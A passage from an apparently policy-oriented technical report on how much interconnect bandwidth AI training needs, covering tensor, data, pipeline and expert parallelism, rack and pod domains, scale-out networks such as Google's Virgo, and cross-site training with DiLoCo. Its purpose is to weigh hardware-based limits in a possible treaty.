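The model's size and the number of chips per copy cancel out. The ratio depends on T because the chips exchange gradients once per step, however much text they have processed since the last exchange. With 100,000 tokens per copy, 100 GB/s and the same chip speed as before, the ratio is about 0.07. Even if none of this traffic overlapped with calculation, the chips would still spend 94 percent of their time calculating.

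Real runs can have values of T in this range. For the stage of the Nemotron-4 run that used 16 copies, the published step time and utilization imply roughly 200,000 tokens per copy. Bandwidth outside the domain varies more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run on 6,144 GB300 GPUs with 400 Gbit/s per GPU between racks, half the figure Nvidia lists for this system. That doubles the ratio to 0.13, which is still tolerable. Each GPU had 18 times as much bandwidth inside its domain as outside.

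Data parallelism also has limits. If a developer keeps the batch at 10 million tokens, 100 copies of the model get 100,000 tokens each, but 1,000 copies get only 10,000 each, and the ratio rises to 0.67. A larger batch would lower the ratio, but beyond some size, adding more text to each step improves the model little. Over much slower links, such as those between sites, developers need other ways to reduce the traffic.

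One common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, generates much heavier traffic, so a rule can't treat all data-parallel traffic as light. To save memory, each chip stores only a fraction of the parameters and collects the rest from the others, layer by layer, as needed. The chips do this once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, then combine gradients, so each chip sends about 6P bytes per microbatch. If each chip processes t tokens per microbatch, the ratio is F / (t × b). With 8,192 tokens and 100 GB/s, it is about 1.2, as high as for tensor parallelism outside the domain. The software can hide part of the communication time by fetching the next layer's parameters while the chips work on the current one.

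Pipeline parallelism sends the least data. For each token, a stage sends 2h bytes in the forward pass and another 2h in the backward pass, while performing 72h² operations per layer. If a stage has L layers and its chips share the sending, the ratio is F / (18 × h × L × b), or about 0.004 for eight layers of the width used above.

The main drawback of a pipeline is idle time that even a faster link cannot remove. At the start of a step, the later stages wait for the first microbatch, and at the end, the early stages run out of work. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and m microbatches, chips are idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. With four stages, that is 27 percent for eight microbatches and 9 percent for 32. More elaborate schedules reduce the idle time, but they send data more often or need more memory.

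### What mixture-of-experts models change

The tensor and data calculations above assume a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some, but the copies still have to exchange gradients for all of them. The data-parallel ratio therefore becomes

(2/3) × F / (T × b) × (total parameters / active parameters)

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, so its ratio of gradient traffic to computation is ten times that of a dense model. At 100,000 tokens per copy, the ratio is 0.67, compared with 0.07 for a dense model. Developers can compensate by processing more text between exchanges. This is easier because one full set of experts usually spans many chips, and T counts all the text those chips process together.

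Expert parallelism also adds its own traffic. Suppose a layer sends each token to K experts, all on other chips. Two transfers forward and two backward, at 2h bytes per expert, make 8Kh bytes. The common type of expert has three matrices, each h by w, where w is the expert's own inner width. The K experts therefore perform 18 × K × h × w operations for each token. Leaving out the rest of the layer,

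communication / compute ≈ (4/9) × F / (w × B)

For experts 2,048 wide, the ratio is 0.24 at 900 GB/s and 2.2 at 100 GB/s, so this traffic benefits from fast links at least as much as tensor parallelism does. But the formula doesn't include the number of chips, so an expert group can, to a first approximation, spread over a whole rack without sending more data per chip, whereas a tensor group becomes less efficient as it grows. Large domains are therefore mainly useful for mixture-of-experts models.

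The width w has been shrinking because developers now prefer many small experts to a few large ones. Some designs reduce the traffic in other ways. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, compresses each token from 8,192 numbers to 2,048 before sending it to the experts.

Expert traffic is also uneven, because the router decides during training where each token goes. After 12 trillion tokens of training, the busiest expert in Nemotron 3 Ultra's worst layer received about 12 times its even share of tokens. The chip holding such an expert can delay all the others. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a torus suits the regular exchanges of tensor and pipeline parallelism better than this less predictable traffic.

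### What bandwidth leaves out

Faster links don't shorten the time that chips in a domain spend waiting for one another. Devraj and colleagues traced 78 percent of this waiting to matrix multiplications that took slightly longer on one GPU than on another. The slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next, so replacing a faulty one would not have helped. Locking all the GPUs to the same clock speed reduced the waiting but did not eliminate it, and it slowed training by up to 14 percent. The waiting was worse for expert traffic, where the typical GPU in a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model spent over 60 percent of its expert communication time waiting.

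Waiting makes the domain's advantage smaller than the bandwidth figures suggest. In the example with eight chips, sending data inside the domain takes 0.12 times as long as calculating. If waiting makes up 40 percent of the total communication time, roughly the share Devraj and colleagues report for tensor parallelism in an 8-GPU domain, communication takes 0.20 times as long as calculating in total. Outside the domain, the same wait would raise the total only from 1.1 to about 1.2. Leaving the domain would therefore make communication take about six times as long, instead of nine.

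The evidence for larger domains comes only from simulations. In one, a 72-GPU domain needed 3.3 times as much bandwidth to keep communication within 12 percent of each step as a simulator that ignored waiting had predicted. The researchers checked the underlying model by fitting it to a 4-GPU run and comparing its predictions with a 128-GPU run. The variation in computing times grew about as predicted, but the 128 GPUs were in separate four-GPU servers, so the result for a single 72-GPU domain is still an extrapolation.

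Data also arrives sooner inside a domain, after a delay of 100 to 250 nanoseconds, compared with 2 to 10 microseconds outside it, according to Bernadskiy and colleagues. Small messages are easier to send inside a domain too. In an Nvidia domain, a GPU can write directly into another GPU's memory in pieces of 32 bytes or less, according to *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026). To reach a GPU outside the domain, it needs a network card, which handles messages of kilobytes. Expert parallelism produces many small messages, and Tao and colleagues suspect that these can overwhelm a network card before they fill its link. Their software therefore bundles tokens sent between servers into larger messages.

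All the ratios so far assume that a chip either calculates or communicates at any one time. Doing both at once hides some of the communication time, but the two activities compete for the same parts of the chip. Tao and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs in two servers by running an expert calculation and a token transfer together. The calculation took 23 to 27 percent longer than it did alone, but the total time was still 22 to 25 percent shorter than running one after the other.

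Overlapping communication with calculation did not help in the fuller tests. Each expert layer's work was divided into four waves, so that the chips could send one wave while calculating another. One traced forward pass took 60.2 milliseconds with waves and 56.8 without, and the best setting without waves beat every setting with them. Other teams, including the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, report gains from overlap. A developer forced onto slower links could therefore probably overlap part of the extra traffic with calculation, but should expect some overhead from doing so.

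### Training on small domains, and across racks

Developers can train models with small domains, as the Olmo-core work shows. Tao and colleagues used servers with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs each. They made each expert group exactly eight GPUs wide to keep its traffic on the fast links inside a server, and sent pipeline and gradient traffic between servers. They left out tensor parallelism because every expert fit on one GPU and the added traffic would have competed with expert traffic for the same links.

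Their largest regular configuration was a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. Each copy of the model used eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs, so it spanned eight domains. The GPUs achieved 38 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, compared with 40 percent for a 12.9-billion-parameter model whose copies each fit on a single GPU. The comparison is not controlled, because the larger model did much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. A 296-billion-parameter model that used 16-bit arithmetic reached 34 percent. Routing in these measurements was also random, which spreads the load across experts more evenly than a real router might. The network between servers provided 800 Gbit/s per GPU, which the researchers call unusually good.

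Even so, training a model split over eight small domains was practical. This undermines any rule that treats the domain as the largest set of chips that can train one model. It also suggests that a limit on domain size would mostly change how developers arrange their training runs.

Expert traffic can leave the domain by accident, as it did when Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra. During reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, Nvidia used GB200 racks with 72 GPUs each. The software that assigned work to GPUs had no information about which ones shared a rack. Expert groups could therefore "silently span racks", in the words of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, and their traffic went over InfiniBand instead of NVLink.

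To fix this, Nvidia's engineers added a script that reads an identifier shared by all GPUs in the same NVLink domain and passes it to the scheduler. The scheduler then sorts the GPUs by domain and position so that each expert group stays within one rack. If a rack doesn't have enough free GPUs for a complete group, the software can leave the spare ones out. The change made the whole process 20 percent faster.

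With badly placed groups, the run worked at about 83 percent of the speed it reached later, though nothing crashed and the model kept learning. The slowdown is much smaller than a ninefold or larger drop in bandwidth might suggest, probably because some groups already sat within one rack and expert traffic takes up only part of each step. Reinforcement learning also involves generating text and running code the model writes, so the penalty for ordinary pretraining could be different.

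Nvidia also chose to let expert groups span racks, which shows that expert traffic can physically leave a domain. In a final phase of pretraining, which taught the model to handle texts of up to a million tokens, it used 128-way expert parallelism on GB200 GPUs, which come 72 to a rack. This phase covered only 33 billion of the roughly 20 trillion training tokens, so Nvidia could tolerate lower efficiency.

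The highest estimates of the benefit of a larger domain come from Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter, which sells a technology for building such domains, optical links that stack under a chip. They modeled the training of a 4.7-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 32,768 hypothetical GPUs, each about twice as fast as Nvidia's Rubin. They compared domains of 144 GPUs with 14.4 Tbit/s per GPU, roughly the limit for copper, to domains of 512 GPUs with 32 Tbit/s per GPU.

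Training took 1.6 times as long with the smaller domains when the model used one of 32 large experts for each token, and 2.7 times as long when it used 8 of 256 small ones. The researchers also compared the two bandwidths with 512 GPUs per domain in both cases, and training over the slower links took only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. The tensor formula above gives a similar result for this setup, about 1.5. The size of the domain accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 1.1 for large experts and 2.1 for small ones.

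The setup favors the larger domain. The researchers used tensor groups of 16 GPUs and spread each full set of experts over 32 groups, or exactly 512 GPUs. All expert traffic therefore fits inside the 512-GPU domain, while a 144-GPU domain has room for only nine of the 32 groups. A developer limited to smaller domains would choose a different arrangement, as Tao and colleagues did. Even if the estimate is right, a determined developer could make up for a 2.7-fold slowdown with a longer run or more chips.

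## Is one domain enough for the largest training runs?

A single rack is far too small for the largest training runs. At 16-bit precision, a 72-GPU rack would need more than a century for a run that developers finish in months by connecting hundreds or thousands of racks. A full TPU pod has more than a hundred times as many chips and could finish some of these runs within a year if it used low-precision arithmetic.

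### How long one rack or one pod would take

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably larger. The New York Times put it at nearly 10^27 operations, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The example below uses Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, and every duration in it would roughly double for Astra.

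A GB300 GPU performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at 40 percent utilization it does 10^15 useful ones. For a rack of 72,

time = 5 × 10^26 / (72 × 10^15) ≈ 7 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 220 years

Finishing in 100 days would take about 58,000 GPUs, or about 800 racks. A run the size of Astra would need about 116,000 GPUs, or about 1,600 racks.

OpenAI's account fits this estimate. It trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVLink72, which comes in 72-GPU racks, so Astra's training joined about 1,400 domains. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives Huang's figure as 100,000 server racks instead, which would contain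 7.2 million GPUs.

For a single rack, time is a bigger obstacle than memory. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, like GPT-4, needs up to 10.8 terabytes of memory for its parameters and the running statistics that training software keeps about them. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes. Even if the intermediate results also fit, training the model on one rack would take years.

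Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months inefficient, because chips and training methods keep improving and a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early. In nine months, a GB300 rack could do about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 2.15 × 10^25 that Patel and Nishball give for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Six racks could reach 10^25 operations in the same time.

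At 40 percent of its 4-bit peak of 121 exaflops, a TPU 8t superpod would finish the 5 × 10^26 operations in about 120 days. That time is not comparable with the 220 years for the GB300 rack, which assume 16-bit arithmetic. The table compares the superpod with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack, using the same precision for both and 40 percent utilization throughout.

| Precision | One Vera Rubin rack | One TPU 8t superpod | Racks equal to one superpod |
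|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 140 years | 1.3 to 2.9 years | 48 to 105 |
| 8-bit | 31 years | 8 months | 48 |
| 4-bit | 16 years | 4 months | 48 |

The superpod's 8-bit time follows from Gupta and Mugazambi's remark that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the chip's matrix unit. Its 16-bit time is a range because its 16-bit speed could be from about 14,000 to 30,500 H100-equivalents.

The times for low precision are somewhat optimistic because developers usually keep part of the arithmetic at higher precision, and utilization tends to be lower when the chip's peak throughput is higher. In 2024, Patel and Nishball put the best utilization on trillion-parameter runs at 40 percent for 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent for 8-bit.

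One superpod could therefore repeat Grok 4's training within Epoch AI's nine-month limit at 4-bit precision and, with little margin, at 8-bit, but not at 16-bit. A run as large as Astra would take about eight months at 4-bit. Precision matters for any threshold stated as a total number of operations, because the same pod reaches it at least four times as fast with 4-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit.

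A single pod may not remain large enough for very large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but a full TPU 8t pod is only about 1.4 times as fast as a full Ironwood pod at 8-bit precision.

An agreement that counts by domain would record the same training run very differently depending on the hardware. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days would appear as 800 entries if the developer used GB300 racks, each far too slow to attract attention, and as one or a few entries if the developer used TPU pods. The rack falls far short of the inclusion test, while the superpod passes it for some very large runs but not others, depending on the precision and the deadline.

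### How developers join hundreds of racks

Data leaves a domain through network cards. In the H100 clusters that Patel and Nishball describe, each GPU has its own card with a 400 Gbit/s link to a nearby "leaf" switch. The leaf switches connect to a layer of "spine" switches, and larger clusters add more layers above those.

A network is non-blocking if all its chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to. As inside a domain, two layers of switches with r ports each can connect at most r²/2 chips without blocking, and a third layer raises the limit to r³/4. With 64-port switches, the limits are 2,048 chips for two layers and 65,536 for three, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a fourth layer. Each extra layer adds switches and optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that the cost kept everyone from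 building non-blocking networks for very large GPU clusters.

Developers built "islands" instead, with full bandwidth inside each island and less between them. An older Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs had eight islands. The top layer of switches could carry only a seventh of the traffic the islands could send, which engineers call 7:1 oversubscription. With 400 Gbit/s network cards, each GPU gets about 57 Gbit/s, or 7 GB/s, to other islands when all GPUs send at once. Patel and Nishball also describe a cluster of 98,304 H100s in four islands of 24,576, again with 7:1 oversubscription between islands.

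Developers fit their runs to these steps in bandwidth. They typically kept tensor parallelism inside a server and pipeline parallelism inside an island, and used data parallelism between islands. An island is larger than a fast-interconnect domain, and bandwidth drops sevenfold at its edge. A rack's NVLink cabling does not indicate where that edge is.

Distance adds to the cost. Copper cables work up to about 3 meters, and the cheapest optical links work up to about 50 meters. Links that reach between 500 meters and 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much as the cheapest optical links, and those for longer distances within a campus can cost more than ten times as much, according to Patel and Nishball.

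Placing leaf switches involves a trade-off between fewer network hops and shorter cables. Nvidia recommends connecting the eight GPUs of an H100 server to eight different leaf switches. GPUs in distant servers can then often reach each other through a single switch, which helps expert parallelism, but many of the cables are too long for copper. Some operators put the leaf switches among the GPU racks instead. In a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, this replaces 98,304 optical transceivers with copper cables. Copper also reduces a switch's power use from as much as 1,500 watts to 747.

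All these limits raise the price of a large cluster, but they don't set a maximum size. A developer who can pay for 1,400 racks can usually pay for a network to join them, and Huang has spoken of bringing 400,000 GPUs, or about 5,600 racks, online for what comes after Astra.

### Google's Virgo network

Google addresses the layer problem with Virgo, a scale-out network it announced in April 2026. According to Siman-Tov and Singh, Virgo can join 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 superpods, with only two layers of switches and no oversubscription. By the formula above, this requires switches with about 520 ports each.

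Independent switching planes, parallel networks that each carry part of the traffic, probably make this possible. If a chip splits its connection among several planes, each link can be slower, so a switch with the same total capacity can have more ports. A fault in one plane also leaves the others working.

Google gives Virgo's bisection bandwidth as 47 petabits per second. Bisection bandwidth is the rate at which two halves of a network can exchange data when every chip takes part. Divided among 134,000 chips, it comes to 350 Gbit/s each, slightly less than the 400 Gbit/s of a chip's link. The 47 petabits must be the total for both directions, because if it were for one direction, each of the 67,000 chips in the sending half would have 700 Gbit/s, more than its link can carry.

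Virgo provides 350 Gbit/s, or about 44 GB/s, per chip. This is close to what distant chips in one pod can exchange when all of them send at once, so the edge of a pod is a clear boundary only for traffic between nearby chips.

Joining 14 pods also requires software that sends little data between them. Patel and Nishball describe the usual method for adding up gradients across pods or islands:

1. The chips in each pod add up their gradients over the fast links, so that each chip holds the pod's total for a small share of the parameters.
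2. Each chip exchanges its share with its counterparts in the other pods over the slower network.
3. The chips in each pod pass the combined totals to one another over the fast links.

Only the middle step leaves the pod. The earlier formula for data parallelism, (2/3) × F / (T × b), still gives the ratio of exchange time to calculation time at peak speed if T is the number of tokens one pod processes per step. If the 14 pods share a batch of 14 million tokens, T is a million. With F at about 3.15 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second per chip and b at 44 GB/s, the exchange takes about 5 percent as long as the calculation. For a mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many total as active parameters, it takes nearly half as long. At 40 percent utilization the calculation is slower, so that model's ratio falls to about a fifth, and the software can run part of the exchange during the backward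 pass.

Virgo's full bandwidth matters more because traffic comes in bursts than because of its average volume. Chips that train one model together finish calculating at about the same moment and then all send data at once. Siman-Tov and Singh show bursts shorter than a millisecond that use a link's entire capacity.

Google could train across pods before Virgo. In 2024, when its largest pod had 8,960 chips, it used the front-side network for this, as Patel and Nishball note, and gave that network more capacity than most GPU clusters gave theirs. Within a site, Virgo moves this traffic to a dedicated network and gives each chip up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation.

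Gupta and Mugazambi say a full Virgo network delivers over 1,700 exaflops "with near-linear scaling performance." That total is just the chip's 4-bit peak multiplied by 134,000, and Google gives no utilization figure to support its "near-linear" description. If scaling is near-linear at 40 percent utilization, 14 pods could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine days at 4 bits, or about five weeks at 16 bits under the halving rule.

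Siman-Tov and Singh call the result "a single compute domain," although it contains 14 fast-interconnect domains. If a treaty used the word "domain" without defining it, an operator could choose either meaning.

### What happens to utilization

Published training runs lost little utilization as they spread over more domains. Nvidia trained its 2024 model Nemotron-4 340B on eight-GPU servers, and utilization fell from 42.4 percent on 192 servers to 41.0 percent on 768. Utilization for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, fell from 43 percent on 8,192 H100s to 41 percent on 16,384. Meta kept the batch size the same, so each copy of the model had half as much text to process between exchanges.

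These results are old, and the runs were much smaller than Astra's. Recent figures are scarcer. In the 2026 work on Olmo-core, Tao and colleagues reached 38 percent utilization with a model whose copies each spanned eight small domains, but on only 512 GPUs. Calculating Astra's utilization would require the length of the run and the precision of its arithmetic, in addition to its reported size and number of GPUs.

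Failures become a larger problem as clusters grow. Patel and Nishball consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link fails once every five years on average. A link then fails somewhere in the cluster about every 26 minutes. If the software saves its progress every 100 steps and each step takes 2 seconds, the cluster loses about 100 seconds of work per failure on average. This wastes around 6 percent of the cluster's time, not counting the time needed to restart the run.

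Developers can avoid most of this loss by keeping spare servers running and letting a replacement copy the model's current state from other GPUs over the network. Copying 80 gigabytes at 400 Gbit/s takes 1.6 seconds, and the run loses only one step. Most leading laboratories did this in 2024, according to Patel and Nishball, while many smaller companies still restarted from saved copies. Google's software for Virgo checks for chips that have slowed down or stopped responding, so operators can find the cause quickly.

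The most detailed recent measurements come from Raffi and colleagues, who ran tests on a GB300 rack, an 8-GPU A100 server and four European supercomputers, with up to about 2,000 GPUs in one job. Their benchmark sends real data between GPUs but replaces the calculation with a pause, whose length they derive from the chip's published peak speed, so it measures communication and scaling but not utilization. On one server, an ordinary training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark, so communication probably takes up a smaller share of the time in real training than in the benchmark.

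Communication took less than about 10 percent of the time inside the A100 server, but 30 to 80 percent on the supercomputers, even with only a few servers. The supercomputers' networks provide 100 or 200 Gbit/s per GPU, compared with up to 800 in a GB300 system, though their GPUs are also slower.

Once a job had spread beyond one server, adding more servers usually reduced its efficiency much less than the initial spread had. Jobs that combined data and pipeline parallelism, with or without tensor or expert parallelism, typically kept 80 to 95 percent of their efficiency as they grew. On JUPITER, a German supercomputer, the figure dropped to around 75 percent. Raffi and colleagues calculated efficiency relative to the smallest job of each kind, which for tensor parallelism already used 256 GPUs. The percentages therefore exclude the efficiency lost in leaving the first domain and measure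 only the loss from adding more domains.

Simple data parallelism did far worse. Each doubling of GPUs cut its efficiency by 10 to 30 percent, and in some cases efficiency fell below 50 percent with 64 GPUs. The test used a small image model that gave the chips little to calculate between exchanges of data. Even inside the GB300 rack, the method's efficiency fell to 80 to 85 percent with 32 to 64 GPUs. How a developer divides the work can matter as much as whether the traffic stays inside a domain.

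Fully sharded data parallelism sends much more data than simple data parallelism, but its communication took less than 10 percent of the time. The software fetched parameters while the chips were calculating, and it divided each copy of the model among only eight GPUs. The largest test of this method used 256 GPUs, so the result is weak evidence about a run on 100,000.

Sharing a network with other users can slow jobs far more than sharing the GB300 rack did. When Raffi and colleagues ran several jobs in the rack at once, nearly all slowdowns were below 1.5 percent. On JUPITER, a 224-GPU job that used tensor parallelism slowed by about 15 percent on average when its servers were scattered across the machine, but by 5 percent when the scheduler kept groups of four servers on the same switch. On Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, some expert-parallel jobs with about 1,000 GPUs had average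 slowdowns of up to 65 percent after the scheduler spread them over more than ten parts of the network. A developer with a dedicated cluster can avoid most such interference, but someone trying to hide a large run among other customers' jobs in a shared data center could not count on doing so.

For a dedicated run, then, the rack mainly affects how efficiently the chips work, while money and power limit how many racks the run can use. The largest clusters may outgrow a scale-out network like Virgo. Google says its software can manage a cluster of more than a million TPUs. Such a cluster would fill more than seven Virgo networks, so some of its training traffic would have to travel over other links.

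## Can chips in different buildings train one model together?

Chips in different buildings can train one model, and Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models that way in 2023. The fast links end at the edge of a rack or pod, but developers can arrange a run so that only a modest amount of data has to travel beyond them. If the sites exchange gradients at every training step, a large model needs dedicated fiber. If each site trains alone for a while between exchanges, much slower connections are enough, but the model may be worse. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because chips at one site can generate answers while chips at another update the model.

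### How much bandwidth two sites need

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters by data parallelism, with at least one copy of the model at each site. A training step takes 20 seconds. As in runs that join several TPU pods, the chips at a site first add up their gradients locally, so only one total per parameter has to leave. At two bytes each, the totals come to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and each site sends them to the other:

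bandwidth = 16 terabits / 20 seconds = 0.8 Tbit/s each way

The traffic between the sites averages 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), which is the speed of a single GPU's network connection in a GB300 rack. This total does not depend on the number of chips. If each site has 50,000 chips, the average is 16 megabits per second (Mbit/s) per chip, a fifty-thousandth of what each chip can send over the scale-out network.

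The 0.8 Tbit/s is a minimum because it is enough only if the exchange can take the whole step, and software can overlap just part of the exchange with the backward pass. If the chips wait for the exchange and the developer accepts a 5 percent slowdown, the exchange has to finish in one second.

| Time allowed for the exchange | Bandwidth each way | Channels of 800 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (the whole step) | 0.8 Tbit/s | 1 |
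| 5 seconds | 3.2 Tbit/s | 4 |
| 1 second | 16 Tbit/s | 20 |

Epoch AI assumes that long-distance links use equipment that carries 64 such channels on one pair of fibers. Even the one-second exchange would fill less than a third of one pair's capacity and use 4 percent of the 400 Tbit/s that Microsoft reports for its long-distance network.

Adding sites raises the traffic only a little. With the ring method, each site sends one copy of the totals if there are two sites and 1.75 copies if there are eight. The minimum for eight sites is 1.4 Tbit/s, and it would not exceed 1.6 Tbit/s with any number of sites. Doubling the model's size or halving the step time doubles the requirement.

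### What distance adds

Distance adds little delay to an exchange of gradients. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. The delay is about 5.6 milliseconds each way, so a round trip takes less than a thousandth of a 20-second training step. Fiber running halfway around the Earth would add about a tenth of a second each way, which is still tolerable for one exchange per step.

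Tensor parallelism is different because a 100-layer model needs 400 exchanges per microbatch. At 5.6 milliseconds per exchange, the delay alone would add more than 2 seconds. The eight-chip group in the earlier example needs about 2 seconds to process a microbatch of 8,192 tokens, so splitting it between Wisconsin and Atlanta would halve its speed even if bandwidth were unlimited. Developers who join distant sites therefore keep each tensor group within one site and exchange gradients between sites.

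### Completed runs and advertised capacity

Google has published the clearest evidence that such runs have been completed. It trained Gemini Ultra on TPU v4 superpods of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). Each copy of the model was divided among chips within a superpod, and the superpods exchanged gradients with each other. Chips in different superpods could therefore train the same model, but the superpod boundary determined which kind of traffic passed between them.

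*Gemini 2.5* (2025) also describes synchronous data-parallel training across multiple data centers, using several pods of 8,960 chips each from Google's newer TPU v5p generation. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the software dropped the affected group of chips within tens of seconds and continued at about 97 percent of normal speed until the group recovered. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

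Both runs kept their chips busy most of the time. Google reports a goodput of 97 percent for its largest job in 2023, meaning that 97 percent of elapsed time was spent on useful new steps. For Gemini 2.5, it reports that chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time. About 4.5 percent of the steps in that run repeated earlier work, so its goodput by the 2023 definition was closer to 89 percent. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) treats the 97 percent as comparable to the 93.4 percent, which includes time spent on repeated steps.

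Neither percentage shows how much the distance between sites slowed training. Failures account for nearly all the time that the Gemini 2.5 chips did not spend computing, so Google must count any wait for another site's gradients as part of a normal step. Google also gives no distances or bandwidths. Epoch AI describes the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 as close together, so the run proves that one model can be trained across several buildings but provides little evidence about training across separate regions.

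There is less evidence from other developers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested a similar method in 2025 on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to *multicluster training*, but two clusters can share a site. *Multicluster training* also quotes an OpenAI paper on power use that describes jobs filling most of one data center, or several on the same power grid.

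The largest numbers come from capacity announcements. Gupta and Mugazambi advertise a cluster of more than a million TPUs, which would contain over 100 full TPU 8t superpods, but they name no model that Google has trained at this size.

Microsoft has built linked sites but has not named a model that it trained across them. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, and the Wisconsin site was complete and running by June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Microsoft writes that the network lets sites in different states finish training jobs in weeks instead of months. In the same article, Mark Russinovich, its chief technology officer for Azure, says developers need to be able to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet."

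One large site may still be enough for today's runs. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, these would take about 40 days to perform the nearly 10^27 operations reported for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained at a single site.

Smaller companies can now rent linked sites too. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart that customers can use as one GPU cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Six pairs of leased fiber strands connect the sites. With the equipment Epoch AI assumes, they could carry about 300 Tbit/s, but the actual capacity depends on what WhiteFibre installed at each end.

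| Run or system | Status | Chips | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Completed in 2023 | Several superpods of 4,096 | Multiple data centers |
| Gemini 2.5 | Completed by 2025 | Several pods of 8,960 | Multiple data centers, reportedly close together |
| Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter test | Tested in 2025 | – | Two, 1,000 km apart |
| Google's million-TPU cluster | Advertised in April 2026 | More than 1,000,000 | – |
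| Microsoft Fairwater | Both sites operating, no joint run named | Hundreds of thousands per site | Two, about 1,100 km apart |
| WhiteFibre Continuum | On sale since October 2026 | – | Two, 83 km apart |

### How far synchronized training could spread

Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run would connect about 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites to train one model with 72 trillion parameters. The run would take 100 days and perform 5 × 10^28 operations, about 50 times as many as Astra's.

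In this plan, a training step takes about 5 seconds and exchanging gradients must take no more than a quarter of a second, so training would take at most 5 percent longer even if calculation stopped during the exchange. The 4,800 kilometers of fiber add only 24 milliseconds of delay. To send the gradients in the remaining time, each pair of neighboring sites needs a link of 6 petabits per second, 15 times the capacity Microsoft reports for its network. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

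The 5-second step depends on Epoch AI's assumption of 1.1 billion tokens per batch, which is based on research suggesting that the largest useful batch grows with roughly the square root of the training data. The largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. With a batch that size, the chips would have to complete a step every 0.27 seconds to finish in 100 days, and a 0.22-second exchange would take nearly as long as the calculation. So much training data probably allows a larger batch, but the conclusion relies on extrapolating far beyond published runs.

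### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method from Google DeepMind in which sites exchange updates only once every H steps. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, explain how it works:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own text, using an ordinary training algorithm called the inner optimizer.
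3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, records how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the shared starting copy. It also takes past updates into account, so movement in a consistent direction builds up speed.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the result and returns to the second step.

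For M sites, the average in step 4 is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old parameters − new parameters at each site)

Ordinary data parallelism combines gradients that all the sites calculated from the same parameters. In DiLoCo, each site updates its own copy of the model between exchanges, so its later steps build on parameters that the other sites don't have. The averaged result therefore differs from training on all the text together, and quality can be lower. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original researchers used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

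DiLoCo divides the average traffic by H, but the sites still have to send the whole model at once at each exchange. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late. Developers can reduce the traffic further by using fewer bits for each number they send.

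For the trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps, the average bandwidth between two sites would be:

| Steps between exchanges of the same parameter | Bits per number | Average bandwidth each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary data parallelism) | 16 | 800 Gbit/s |
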